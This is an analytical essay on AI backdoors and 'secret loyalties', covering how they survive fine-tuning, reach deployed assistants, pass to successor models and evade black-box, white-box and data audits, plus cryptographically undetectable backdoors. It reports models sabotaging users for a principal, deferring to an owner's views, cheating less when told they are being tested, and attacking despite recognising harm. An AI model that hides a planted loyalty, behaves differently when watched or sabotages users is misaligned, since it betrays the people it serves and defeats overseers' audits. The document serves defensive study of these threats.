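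*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), the most systematic study, examined separately the factors that two models might share. Preferences passed from teacher to student through numbers even when the two had different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, but usually much more weakly. When both came from the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than any comparison model, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14 per cent did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

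Tang and colleagues also tested a form of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 a teacher from another base model had more effect than one from the student's own. This is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear". When the researchers left animal names out of the comparison in a related test, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. But developers increasingly use this method and would not normally know which words to leave out.

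Most of these models were small, and the traits that crossed between base models were simple preferences. Dubiński and colleagues ran only one cross-model test, on counting letters, and the student did no better than one taught by an ordinary teacher. Treating a distilled model as part of its teacher's lineage is therefore justified only as a precaution. A student built on a different base model from its teacher's probably inherits much less than a fine-tuned copy of the teacher would, unless someone designed the backdoor to transfer between base models.

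### From inherited to usable

A backdoor that survives in a million assistants is useless to a usurper until the trigger reaches them. The assistants run on separate machines, most of which he cannot access. A date, as in *Sleeper Agents*, would be the easiest trigger to deliver, since every assistant that is told the date would receive it on the same day. Boisvert and colleagues hid their trigger in parts of a web page that agents read but people cannot see, so it would reach only the agents that visited the page.

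Wen and colleagues showed that an attacker may not need to send a trigger to a backdoored model. One of their backdoors made a model try to email the user's conversation to an outsider once the conversation grew long enough. The model did so correctly in 1 per cent of trials with conversations under 500 tokens (words or parts of words), and in 75 per cent of those with at least 700. Such a backdoor would suit someone stealing data better than someone seizing power, who would need the assistants to work normally until a particular week and then fail.

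If the trigger reaches a fraction r of the assistants and the hidden behaviour works on a fraction s of those, the number still working is

1,000,000 × (1 − rs)

To leave fewer than 100,000 assistants working, he needs rs to be greater than 0.9. Even if the trigger reached every assistant, a backdoor that worked on 20 per cent of them would leave 800,000 working. One that worked on 76 per cent, the highest rate in Zhan and colleagues' main experiments after both stages of training, would leave 240,000. Of the fine-tuning results above, only Boisvert and colleagues' are high enough. In a supplementary test by Zhan and colleagues, every attack worked after fine-tuning, but they had combined two ways of strengthening the backdoor, and some of the attacker's data overlapped with the developer's.

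Repeating the attack could improve his chances, depending on what the 20 per cent means. If every attempt has an independent 20 per cent chance of working, eleven attempts on each assistant would succeed at least once on about 91 per cent of the assistants (1 − 0.8¹¹). But if the backdoor has survived intact in a fifth of the derivatives and vanished from the rest, repeating the attack would not help. Even a successful attempt may not be enough, because he needs each assistant to stay out of action for days.

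It is hard to predict which derivatives will keep a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a remedy in which a defender trains a second, harmless backdoor into a model that may already contain a malicious one. Among 100 cases in which the harmless backdoor took hold, the original disappeared in about 56 and persisted or changed in about 44. Neither the type of trigger nor the extent of the fine-tuning reliably predicted the outcome. This leaves both the defender and the attacker unsure whether the original backdoor still works.

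The attacker can download and test public derivatives, but not those that companies and ministries keep private. Even if a backdoor survives in a derivative, it may have to be triggered differently. Sumit and colleagues' Gemma teachers, trained with the trigger at the end of a request, often responded to it in the middle too, but their students rarely did. An attacker who had tested only the teacher could therefore put the trigger where the student is unlikely to respond.

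Accidental activation is another risk for whoever planted the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues saw no false triggers in 100 clean tests, but so few tests would almost certainly miss a rate of one in 10,000. If a million assistants each handled ten requests a day, that rate would produce 1,000 false triggers daily. Users might dismiss them as ordinary mistakes, especially if the hidden behaviour was something familiar, such as a refusal.

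All this uncertainty comes from retraining, which many holders don't do. They use the developer's own version, or a copy that somebody has converted to another file format, so their copy contains whatever the original did. Suppose that 60 per cent of the assistants are such copies, that the backdoor always works on them, and that the trigger reaches every assistant. If the backdoor works on 20 per cent of the remaining, fine-tuned assistants, 320,000 are unaffected and the usurper fails. If he has strengthened it so that it works on 76 per cent of them, only 96,000 are unaffected, which is just few enough for him to succeed.

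An attacker who only wants to spy, as Crypto AG's owners did, needs the backdoor to work in far fewer assistants. If it works in 7 per cent of a million assistants, each with one user, it steals login details from 70,000 people.

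## Secret loyalties

The backdoors in those experiments each did one thing chosen in advance, such as uploading a file of login details. Someone planning a coup cannot foresee everything that a million citizens will ask their AI assistants to do during it, so he would be better served by assistants that favour him in general and can work out how to help.

### What counts as a secret loyalty

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* used the term "secret loyalties", and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) later examined the threat in detail. The latter defines a model as secretly loyal if someone has deliberately made it serve a specific actor's interests without telling the people who operate, audit or use it. This actor, called the principal, might be a state, a company or an individual such as an AI company's chief executive.

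Definitions of secret loyalty differ most on whether someone must have planted the loyalty intentionally. The summary in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* includes intention, but the paper's own abstract omits it and counts any undisclosed loyalty to a specific actor. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* separates the origin of a motive from its content, so it allows for accidental loyalties. A model might acquire one because pleasing the chief executive happened to earn high scores in training, or because the people and fictional characters in its training text are often loyal to their creators. The narrower definition, which requires intention, is more useful here because whoever plants a loyalty is waiting to use it.

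A secret loyalty must be to a specific actor, which excludes loyalty to an ideology. Suppose that one model promotes animal welfare because someone trained it to value animals, and another does so only because its principal cares about them. If the principal loses interest, only the second model will stop. The principal can also be an office. A model loyal to whoever is president would transfer its loyalty if a new president were elected, so an incumbent who had planted the loyalty to stay in power would lose the model's support.

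Whether a loyalty is secret depends on who knows about it. Customers expect a shop's assistant to recommend the shop's products, so that loyalty is open. But if a ministry gave citizens assistants that put the government first, and only the ministry knew, the loyalty would be secret from the people it could harm. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties. That seems optimistic when the loyalty is to a head of state, and *AI-Enabled Coups* treats an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders as a danger in its own right.

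A backdoor is a mechanism that need not serve anyone's interests. For example, a vandal could plant one that makes a model write nonsense every January. A secret loyalty may use a backdoor as its trigger, or it may have no trigger. An accidental bias, such as a tendency to overrate one country's products, can benefit someone even if nobody arranged it.

AI researchers call a model a schemer if it acts as though it shares its overseers' aims while pursuing different ones. Most work on scheming concerns goals that emerge by accident, such as an AI that seeks only to make paperclips. A secretly loyal model might hide its aim in much the same way, but it would have a human ally with money and authority, and it could not serve that ally by ruining the world they live in. Unlike an accidental goal, a secret loyalty is also planted by a person, whom the threat of prison may deter.

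### How widely a loyalty operates

Kwon and colleagues describe secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects what the model does. Action breadth is the range of actions the model can then take. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | One action, fixed in advance | Actions the model selects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed signal | When a file names a certain firm, the model adds the same security hole to the code. | After a code phrase, the model uses all its abilities to help the principal. |
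| The model's own judgement | The model assesses whether each user is organising against the principal and, if so, sends the conversation to a fixed address. | The model helps the principal whenever it can do so safely, perhaps by delaying a message or slanting a summary. |

The model that adds a security hole has an ordinary backdoor that serves a particular beneficiary. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with roughly this kind of narrow loyalty, which favoured a principal only under specific conditions. *Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs* reports giving a wider range of actions to one of these models, a small one with a single principal. A narrow loyalty is easier for its maker to test, but he must know in advance what he will need. A broad loyalty could help him in circumstances he didn't foresee, if the model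 has good judgement.

### Who could plant one

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought) identifies hard-to-detect secret loyalties as one of the main ways AI could help a small group seize power. *AI Integrity* (2026) compares who might tamper with a model. Employees have direct access to the training data and machines. States have few limits on their budgets and can break into networks, recruit insiders or compromise suppliers. Terrorists would probably be limited to poisoning public data. States have less reason to hold back than employees do, because a state that is caught faces only diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions, rather than prosecution.

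Dave Banerjee, one of Kwon's co-authors, worries most about states and the leaders of AI companies. Senior executives can reach the training systems, use versions of a model without the usual refusals, and get around monitoring that would stop a junior engineer. They would also be among the last people at the company to lose their jobs to AI. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* argues that someone who tampers with a model is more likely to make it loyal to a person than to implant an ideology, because few people with extreme views can tamper with a leading model, while many of those who could are self-interested.

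At present, an executive who wanted to build a secret loyalty into a model would probably need several engineers to do it and keep quiet. If AI systems did the research, he could give the order to them instead. Banerjee expects attackers to work this way, but thinks they would be exposed because they must tell the AI what they want in fairly plain language, and the company can keep a record of those instructions that they cannot erase.

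### Passing the loyalty on

If someone compromises a model today, it will probably be obsolete by the time they want to use it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) therefore gives the example of a hidden goal to advance one person's interests and spread the same loyalty to other powerful AI systems. It suggests that such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research.

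Models already help build their successors by writing training code, producing training examples, and grading answers. A secretly loyal model doing this work could add a few examples that favour its principal, or give high marks to answers that do. It could do this even if the successor started from fresh random weights, so this route depends less on shared ancestry than the accidental inheritance seen in distillation experiments.

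To last, the loyalty would have to pass from each model to its successor. If each transfer had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the loyalty would reach the fifth successor 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Each attempt would also risk discovery. A loyal model can favour its principal in many ways, but it can alter a successor only by changing the training data, code or grading, which a company can monitor closely. That monitoring is much less useful if the company relies on copies of the same model to do it.

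### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

The best-known case of a commercial model deferring to one person began in July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. In *Grok* (2025), software developer Willison describes asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reports that in another user's test, the model's written reasoning included the line "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered." The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion and immigration, but not when they asked about the best type of mango.

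xAI's standing instructions to Grok did not mention Musk's views. They told Grok to find sources representing all sides of controversial questions. Willison guessed that Grok had connected xAI, its maker, with Musk, xAI's owner, and so looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. The company said that when Grok was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that, as xAI's product, it should find out what xAI or Musk had said and align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction to answer from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The new instruction did not change the underlying model, which xAI had already said it was working to fix.

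Grok 4 only partly met the definition of a secret loyalty. Musk is a specific actor, but repeating his opinions does not always advance his interests. The behaviour was undisclosed, because xAI had not announced it and it ran contrary to xAI's instructions to Grok. But Grok did little to conceal its searches, which any user could see by opening the reasoning.

There is no good evidence that anyone intended the behaviour. xAI had a motive to call it an accident, but the details support its account. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok compared both sides' arguments at length. In another user's test, Grok searched for its own previous statements and answered "Palestine". Somebody who planted a loyalty would have wanted it to be more reliable and harder to detect.

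Musk has also influenced Grok openly. An Associated Press report in The Star, *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025), refers to his deliberate efforts to make it challenge what he considers "woke" orthodoxy. In November 2025 Grok began to flatter him, rating him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and cleverer than Einstein. Musk blamed users' manipulative prompts, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Even if all these episodes were accidental, they could make deliberate loyalties harder to prove. A company that has planted a loyalty can more easily pass it off as a mistake if models often favour their owners by accident.

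### What developers' own rules cover

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, and both contain rules that a secretly loyal model would break. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. One passage, quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, directs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Helping an executive seize power by planting a secret loyalty in the next model would plainly violate this rule. The rule could be a real obstacle to an executive who needed AI models to do the work, unless he had a version that wasn't trained to follow it.

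OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, the company asked for thoughtful answers to sensitive questions that don't promote any particular agenda. A model that slanted its answers towards a principal would break that rule even if nobody had planted the slant. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the Spec contains public commitments about training and deployment, so it also binds the company to some extent.

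Outsiders can use such documents to hold a developer to a standard, but cannot learn from them whether the developer has secretly departed from it. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* pointed out that a company might follow its published rules in the public chatbot while a stronger internal model, used for research, security or lobbying, followed different ones. The documents are also worth protecting, because Anthropic uses the constitution in training, and someone who secretly changed the training copy might give a model a broad loyalty without poisoning thousands of examples.

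### When a loyalty could be catastrophic

In May 2026 Banerjee argued that a secret loyalty could do catastrophic harm only if three conditions held at the same time. The principal must be able to train the intended loyalty, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have the ability and the position to act on it.

Training a secret loyalty into a model could go wrong because models sometimes learn more than their trainers intend. In experiments, some models trained to write insecure code also endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans. An attacker who wanted a model to favour one dictator might similarly end up with a model that praised dictators in general, which people would notice. Banerjee doubts that this will stop attackers for long, since the loyalties in recent experiments did not spread into unrelated behaviour. However, those were narrow loyalties or simple preferences,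 so they are weak evidence about broad loyalties.

He is least certain about concealment. A human spy can think in private and meet a handler unobserved, whereas a company can read much of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and can deny it any private channel to other systems. But a more capable model may be better at hiding the signs its overseers look for.

Banerjee thinks a secretly loyal model might be able to act on its loyalty once it can do any one of three things: automate AI research, persuade people at a superhuman level, or control robots or other physical systems. He expects automated research first because AI companies are already pursuing it, and he calls superhuman persuasion speculative. His list suits a model inside an AI company better than citizens' assistants, because an assistant that handles someone's messages and court petitions can seriously harm that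 person without being superhuman at anything.

### How hard a broad loyalty is to train

Joe Kwon argues that secret loyalties probably need much more poisoned data than simple backdoors, which only link a signal to a response. A broadly loyal model must also recognise opportunities, weigh the risk of discovery and favour its principal in situations unlike any in its training. If that takes thousands of suspicious examples, a developer who inspects the data has a better chance of finding some.

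A critic replied that the model already has nearly all of this. Its training data describes every prominent government and company, as well as countless advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees who hid their motives. A capable model could make a fair attempt at secretly serving a well-known organisation as soon as it was given a one-sentence instruction to do so. Training would then only have to attach an existing pattern of behaviour to a particular principal.

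Kwon accepted that the model has the knowledge, but maintained that making it pursue the principal's interests consistently is a separate and harder task. The critic's example doesn't settle this, because an instruction works only while the model can see it, and a planted loyalty has to last without one. If xAI's account is right, Grok 4 began consulting its owner's opinions on several subjects without anybody training it to, so some deference may be easy to produce. But that deference was inconsistent and visible, so it was of little use to a conspirator.

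Inspecting the data may also be less reliable than Kwon's argument suggests. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues told a Google model to love the United Kingdom and collected its answers to general questions. They removed every overt reference to the country, then trained other developers' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on what was left. Those models still became more favourable to the United Kingdom, for example by naming it as a favourite country. It is unknown whether the method could also make a model plot on the country's behalf, which is much more complex behaviour.

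### A loyalty in a million assistants

If the usurper had planted a broad loyalty in the base model behind the million assistants, he would not need to send them a trigger, because any assistant that read the news could recognise that his coup had begun. Each assistant could also tailor its sabotage to its user, for example by losing a strike organiser's messages or giving a lawyer the wrong filing deadline. These failures would be harder to recognise as an attack than a million identical refusals.

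However, the usurper would be relying on the assistants to judge correctly when to act. If each handled ten requests a day, even one false alarm in ten million requests would mean about one false start a day across all of them. He could reduce the guesswork by giving orders, but the assistants would need a way to tell that the orders were his. Investigators who discovered that method could impersonate him and see what the assistants did.

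Further training by the model's holders might help or hurt the person it is secretly loyal to, and the survival rates measured for backdoors may not apply. If the loyalty slightly affects everyday answers, fine-tuning on examples of honest service will repeatedly contradict it and may gradually remove it. If the loyalty has no effect until a coup, fine-tuning could weaken it only by accident, as with a backdoor. It might also leave the loyalty in place but impair the model's judgement of when to act.

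Banerjee thinks a loyalty planted partway through a developer's training would have to resist later changes. A model that could tell it was in training might give the answers its trainers wanted, leaving them little to correct, though it could not stop anyone from altering its weights. Even a loyalty planted at the very end of training would face later changes, because developers keep updating their models after release and holders fine-tune them.

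If 60 per cent of the assistants are again unmodified copies and the loyalty works in all of them, disabling it through fine-tuning in a quarter of the rest is still enough to make the usurper fail.

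## Checking whom a model serves

Citizens who discovered that their AI assistants were secretly loyal to a usurper could switch them off before he acted. The case against relying on wide possession of AI assumes that they won't find out in time. Signatures and lineage tests can establish where a model came from, but not whether it is secretly loyal to someone. Auditing a model means looking for behaviour that its developer has not disclosed. A black-box audit uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box audit also examines its weights and internal activity.

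### Questioning a loyal model

Lamerton and Roger built their narrowly loyal models so they could audit them. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one unnamed politician. When a user had extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the model encouraged violence, sabotage or terrorism. Otherwise, it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

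The training set contained 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the model encouraged an extremist who supported the politician. In others, it refused to help a user who was not an extremist, or one whose extremism favoured a different politician. In new conversations that met the conditions for the loyalty, all three models showed it about 70 per cent of the time. They showed it at most 1 per cent of the time for other politicians, and at most 2.5 per cent when the user was not an extremist. The refusals in the training set produced this precision. A model trained without them also encouraged extremists who supported other politicians, in 19 per cent of conversations.

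Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty with five black-box techniques. They asked the model directly whom it served. They wrote the opening of its answer, or of its private notes, and let it continue (prefilling). They also had it continue plain text outside the chat format and write both sides of a conversation with a user. They collected 30 answers per model from each technique at each level of auditor knowledge.

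When auditors did not know the politician's name, none of the 1,350 answers they got from the three models revealed the loyalty, even though for a third of those answers they knew what kind of user triggered it. Between 0 and 17 per cent of answers revealed it when they knew the name, depending on the model and technique. Petri, a program that invents scenarios and holds long conversations with a model, could not reliably distinguish loyal models from ordinary ones until it was given both the name and the activating conditions. Even then the evidence was ambiguous, because the smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of Petri's conversations without any loyalty training.

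The detection rates apply to single answers, but an auditor can ask many questions. If each answer had an independent 10 per cent chance of revealing the loyalty, 30 answers would reveal it at least once 96 per cent of the time. Recognising a true confession is harder, because models under pressure often invent hidden objectives. Lamerton and Roger discarded about a third of the confessions flagged by an AI judge because they did not match the planted loyalty, a check that a real auditor could not make without already knowing the loyalty.

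### Reading the training data

An auditor with access to the training data can look for the examples that planted the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with increasing amounts of ordinary ones. They asked a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random conversations from each mixture from 1 (fine) to 5 (very concerning).

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
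|---|---|---|
| 12.5 per cent | 7 | 5 (71 per cent) |
| 6.25 per cent | 5 | 3 (60 per cent) |
| 3.125 per cent | 3 | 1 (33 per cent) |

Models trained on each of the three mixtures acquired the loyalty, with activation rates between 55.5 and 64.5 per cent. Questioning these models exposed it in at most 3 per cent of answers, even when the auditor knew the politician's name. Reading the training data worked much better, although the samples were very small and the monitor missed many poisoned conversations. A sample of 100 conversations from the first mixture would contain 12 or 13 poisoned ones on average, and the monitor gave only five its top rating. Lamerton and Roger point out that one such conversation is enough to start an investigation.

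That is true as long as false alarms are rare. In the most diluted mixture, Haiku gave its top rating to two of roughly 97 harmless conversations. At that rate, a million conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms. If one conversation in 100,000 were poisoned, the million would contain only ten poisoned ones.

Inspectors should find more poisoned training data behind a loyalty than behind a simple backdoor. A model that Lamerton and Roger trained to respond to one fixed phrase did so every time after 896 examples, but instilling the loyalty took the full set of about 60,000. This supports Joe Kwon's view that loyalties take much more poisoned data. Inspectors would still struggle with data like that in *Phantom Transfer*, which contained no overt reference to the country it favoured. Lamerton and Roger conclude that defenders will probably need to inspect data and look inside models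 as well as question them.

### Tools for finding hidden behaviour

Auditors have sometimes uncovered a model's hidden objective. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored answers, and challenged four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label, could recover the objective. In another contest, run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

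Contests between human teams are hard to repeat, because the teams know the answer afterwards. AuditBench instead uses an AI investigator to examine 56 models. The models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B, cover 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in some models with documents describing it and in others with conversations demonstrating it. They also used a weaker and a stronger method of training the models not to confess.

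The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. The table shows selected results, averaged over all the models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5 |
| Many continuations of plain text | Running the model without the chat format | 58.0 |
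| Many messages written as if by the user | Control of the chat format | 53.2 |
| Many prefilled answers | Writing the start of the model's answer | 51.6 |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | Chat | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Internal activity | 22.3 |

The three best tools are black-box, but they need more than an ordinary chat window. Anyone who has downloaded the model's weights can use all three, while a customer of a hosted model can use only what the provider allows. The tools worked well only when a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without the second model, they did no better than chat.

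White-box tools helped less than one might expect. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it slightly. Steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, backfired when used to make models more honest. The models often admitted to misconduct they did not engage in, and the investigator wasted time on false leads.

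One behaviour resembled a narrow loyalty because it depended on who the user was. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. But when the investigator made the model write the user's messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the activating condition without anybody having to guess it. With this technique, the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training. Lamerton and Roger learned nothing from a similar technique until they knew the principal, but they used only ten prompts, three times each.

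A usurper would presumably choose the training method that was hardest to audit. Models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing were caught only 22.2 per cent of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour is more diffuse, because narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model's internal workings. However, a more capable investigator might find more, since theirs was a small model that never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Even then, a list of ten guesses that includes one right answer gives an auditor leads to investigate, not proof.

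### Backdoors that nobody can find

For some models, mathematicians have proved that better tools would not help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few unimportant digits in the application, without the bank noticing that it can.

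Their first construction works for any model. The company adds a check that changes the model's answer when certain minor digits of the input form a valid digital signature for the rest. Only someone with the secret key can produce such an input. However long the bank tested the model, it would have no practical chance of finding an input that revealed a difference from a model without the check. The proof assumes only that nobody can forge the signatures. It is limited to black-box audits, though, and a bank that could read the model's inner workings might notice the check.

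The second construction survives a white-box audit, but applies to a much simpler kind of model called random Fourier features. Such a model takes an input x, a list of numbers, and computes many features of the form

cos(2π(g·x + b))

where g is a list of random numbers, b is one more random number, and g·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It then weighs the features to reach a yes or a no. The dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure exactly, except that it chooses each g so that, for a secret key k, g·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then gives

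cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) ≈ cos(2π(g·x + b) + π) = −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Every feature changes sign, so the answer flips. To anyone without the key, the numbers in g look random. Telling them apart from honestly generated ones requires solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Mathematicians have shown that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A fast method for those lattice problems would remove the guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for neural networks with a single hidden layer. It relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

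The attack needs no special equipment. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with two free Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between clean and backdoored models, although passing these tests is much weaker support than the proof for the claim that the backdoor is undetectable.

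Citizens' assistants are language models, and these proofs cover only simple networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to larger systems, but it assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their models, or scramble them so that nobody can follow how they work. A ministry could reasonably refuse to buy an obfuscated model.

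*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can reproduce what a model has learned about a backdoor's trigger under certain conditions. The attacker must plant the backdoor only through the labels on training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers and others as harmless. If a certain number of labelled examples can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number can run the same training and obtain a working copy of the recogniser. The attacker therefore cannot protect the backdoor by making the rule too complicated for the defender to learn, because the model could not learn it either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof.

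The examples are hard to get. They might come from an earlier attack or from testers who stumbled on the trigger, but there may be none before the week the usurper has chosen. Kaneko also excludes attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training. An executive with access to the training machines could do both, unlike a stranger who poisons web pages.

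### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A holder who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers for training, or that several parties generate them together, and that the company training the model prove it followed the procedure. This works when the company only provides computing power, but it is much harder to apply to a developer that also designs the procedure. Further training is an unreliable way to remove a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger, but an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it.

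Goldwasser (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, develops another approach, which works out the answer to one question from the answers to other, random questions. Suppose the correct answers follow a rule f for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Then

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The holder picks r at random and runs the model on x + r and r, but never on x itself, so the model never receives a trigger contained in x. The paper's "global" method removes every backdoor if the correct answers are close to a function that a few simple wave patterns largely describe. Its "local" methods need less computation but protect only the inputs the holder cares about.

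A loan decision might be regular enough for this, but there is no obvious way to assemble a court petition from a model's replies to random text. The nearest equivalent for an assistant would be to have another program reword each request before the assistant receives it. That could destroy a trigger that depends on exact wording, but it wouldn't affect a loyalty that responds to the request's meaning.

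### Models that recognise tests

An audit only shows how a model behaves during the audit, so a model that can distinguish tests from real use could behave well in the tests and serve its principal the rest of the time. Lamerton and Roger included this in their design by making evidence that the situation was real, and not a researcher probing the model, one of the conditions for the loyalty.

Models are getting better at recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models. This awareness threatens an audit when a model suspects a test much more often during tests than in real use, and changes its behaviour accordingly. If the model were just as suspicious in real conversations, it couldn't use the suspicion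 to choose when to act on a hidden loyalty, and if it held back whenever it suspected a test, it would hardly ever act.

Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 provides some evidence of such changes. It found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema complains, the report gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

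peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect with a single sentence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds more widely, an auditor whose test is obvious could underestimate misconduct by a factor of five.

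Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model suspects it is being tested, so test awareness mainly reduces the value of a clean result. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In the paper's experiments, Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

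### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is secretly loyal to someone. Its audit catches 20 per cent of secretly loyal models and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of honest ones. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. If p is the initial probability, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms, the probability of a secret loyalty after a clean audit is

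p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)] = 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.931) ≈ 4.1 per cent

The ministry has learned very little, because an audit this weak would usually come back clean whether or not the model had a hidden loyalty. It would learn much more from an alarm, which would raise the probability to about 34 per cent. If the model recognised half of the tests and behaved well in them, the detection rate would fall to 10 per cent, and a clean audit would leave the probability at 4.6 per cent.

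The ministry would need an audit that caught more than 81 per cent of secretly loyal models for a single clean result to bring the probability below 1 per cent. If it repeated the weak audit instead, five clean results would reduce the probability to 1.9 per cent if the audits were independent, but auditors who use the same techniques tend to miss the same things. If the first audit failed because nobody thought to ask about the right principal, four more like it would add almost no evidence.

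### A short list of suspects

Dave Banerjee thinks auditors can overcome that problem because there are few plausible principals. He counts about 25 of high priority, including senior officials in the United States, allied countries and rival states, and the heads of AI companies. Including everyone with technical access to the training systems would add 500 to 2,000 of lower priority. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them. This would be an improvement, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing until they knew the principal.

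They would still have to work out what activates the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's static techniques got a revealing answer 18 per cent of the time with both the right name and the right conditions, compared with 4 to 8 per cent when they substituted four other politicians. Petri could not distinguish the true principal from the substitutes when given the name but not the conditions.

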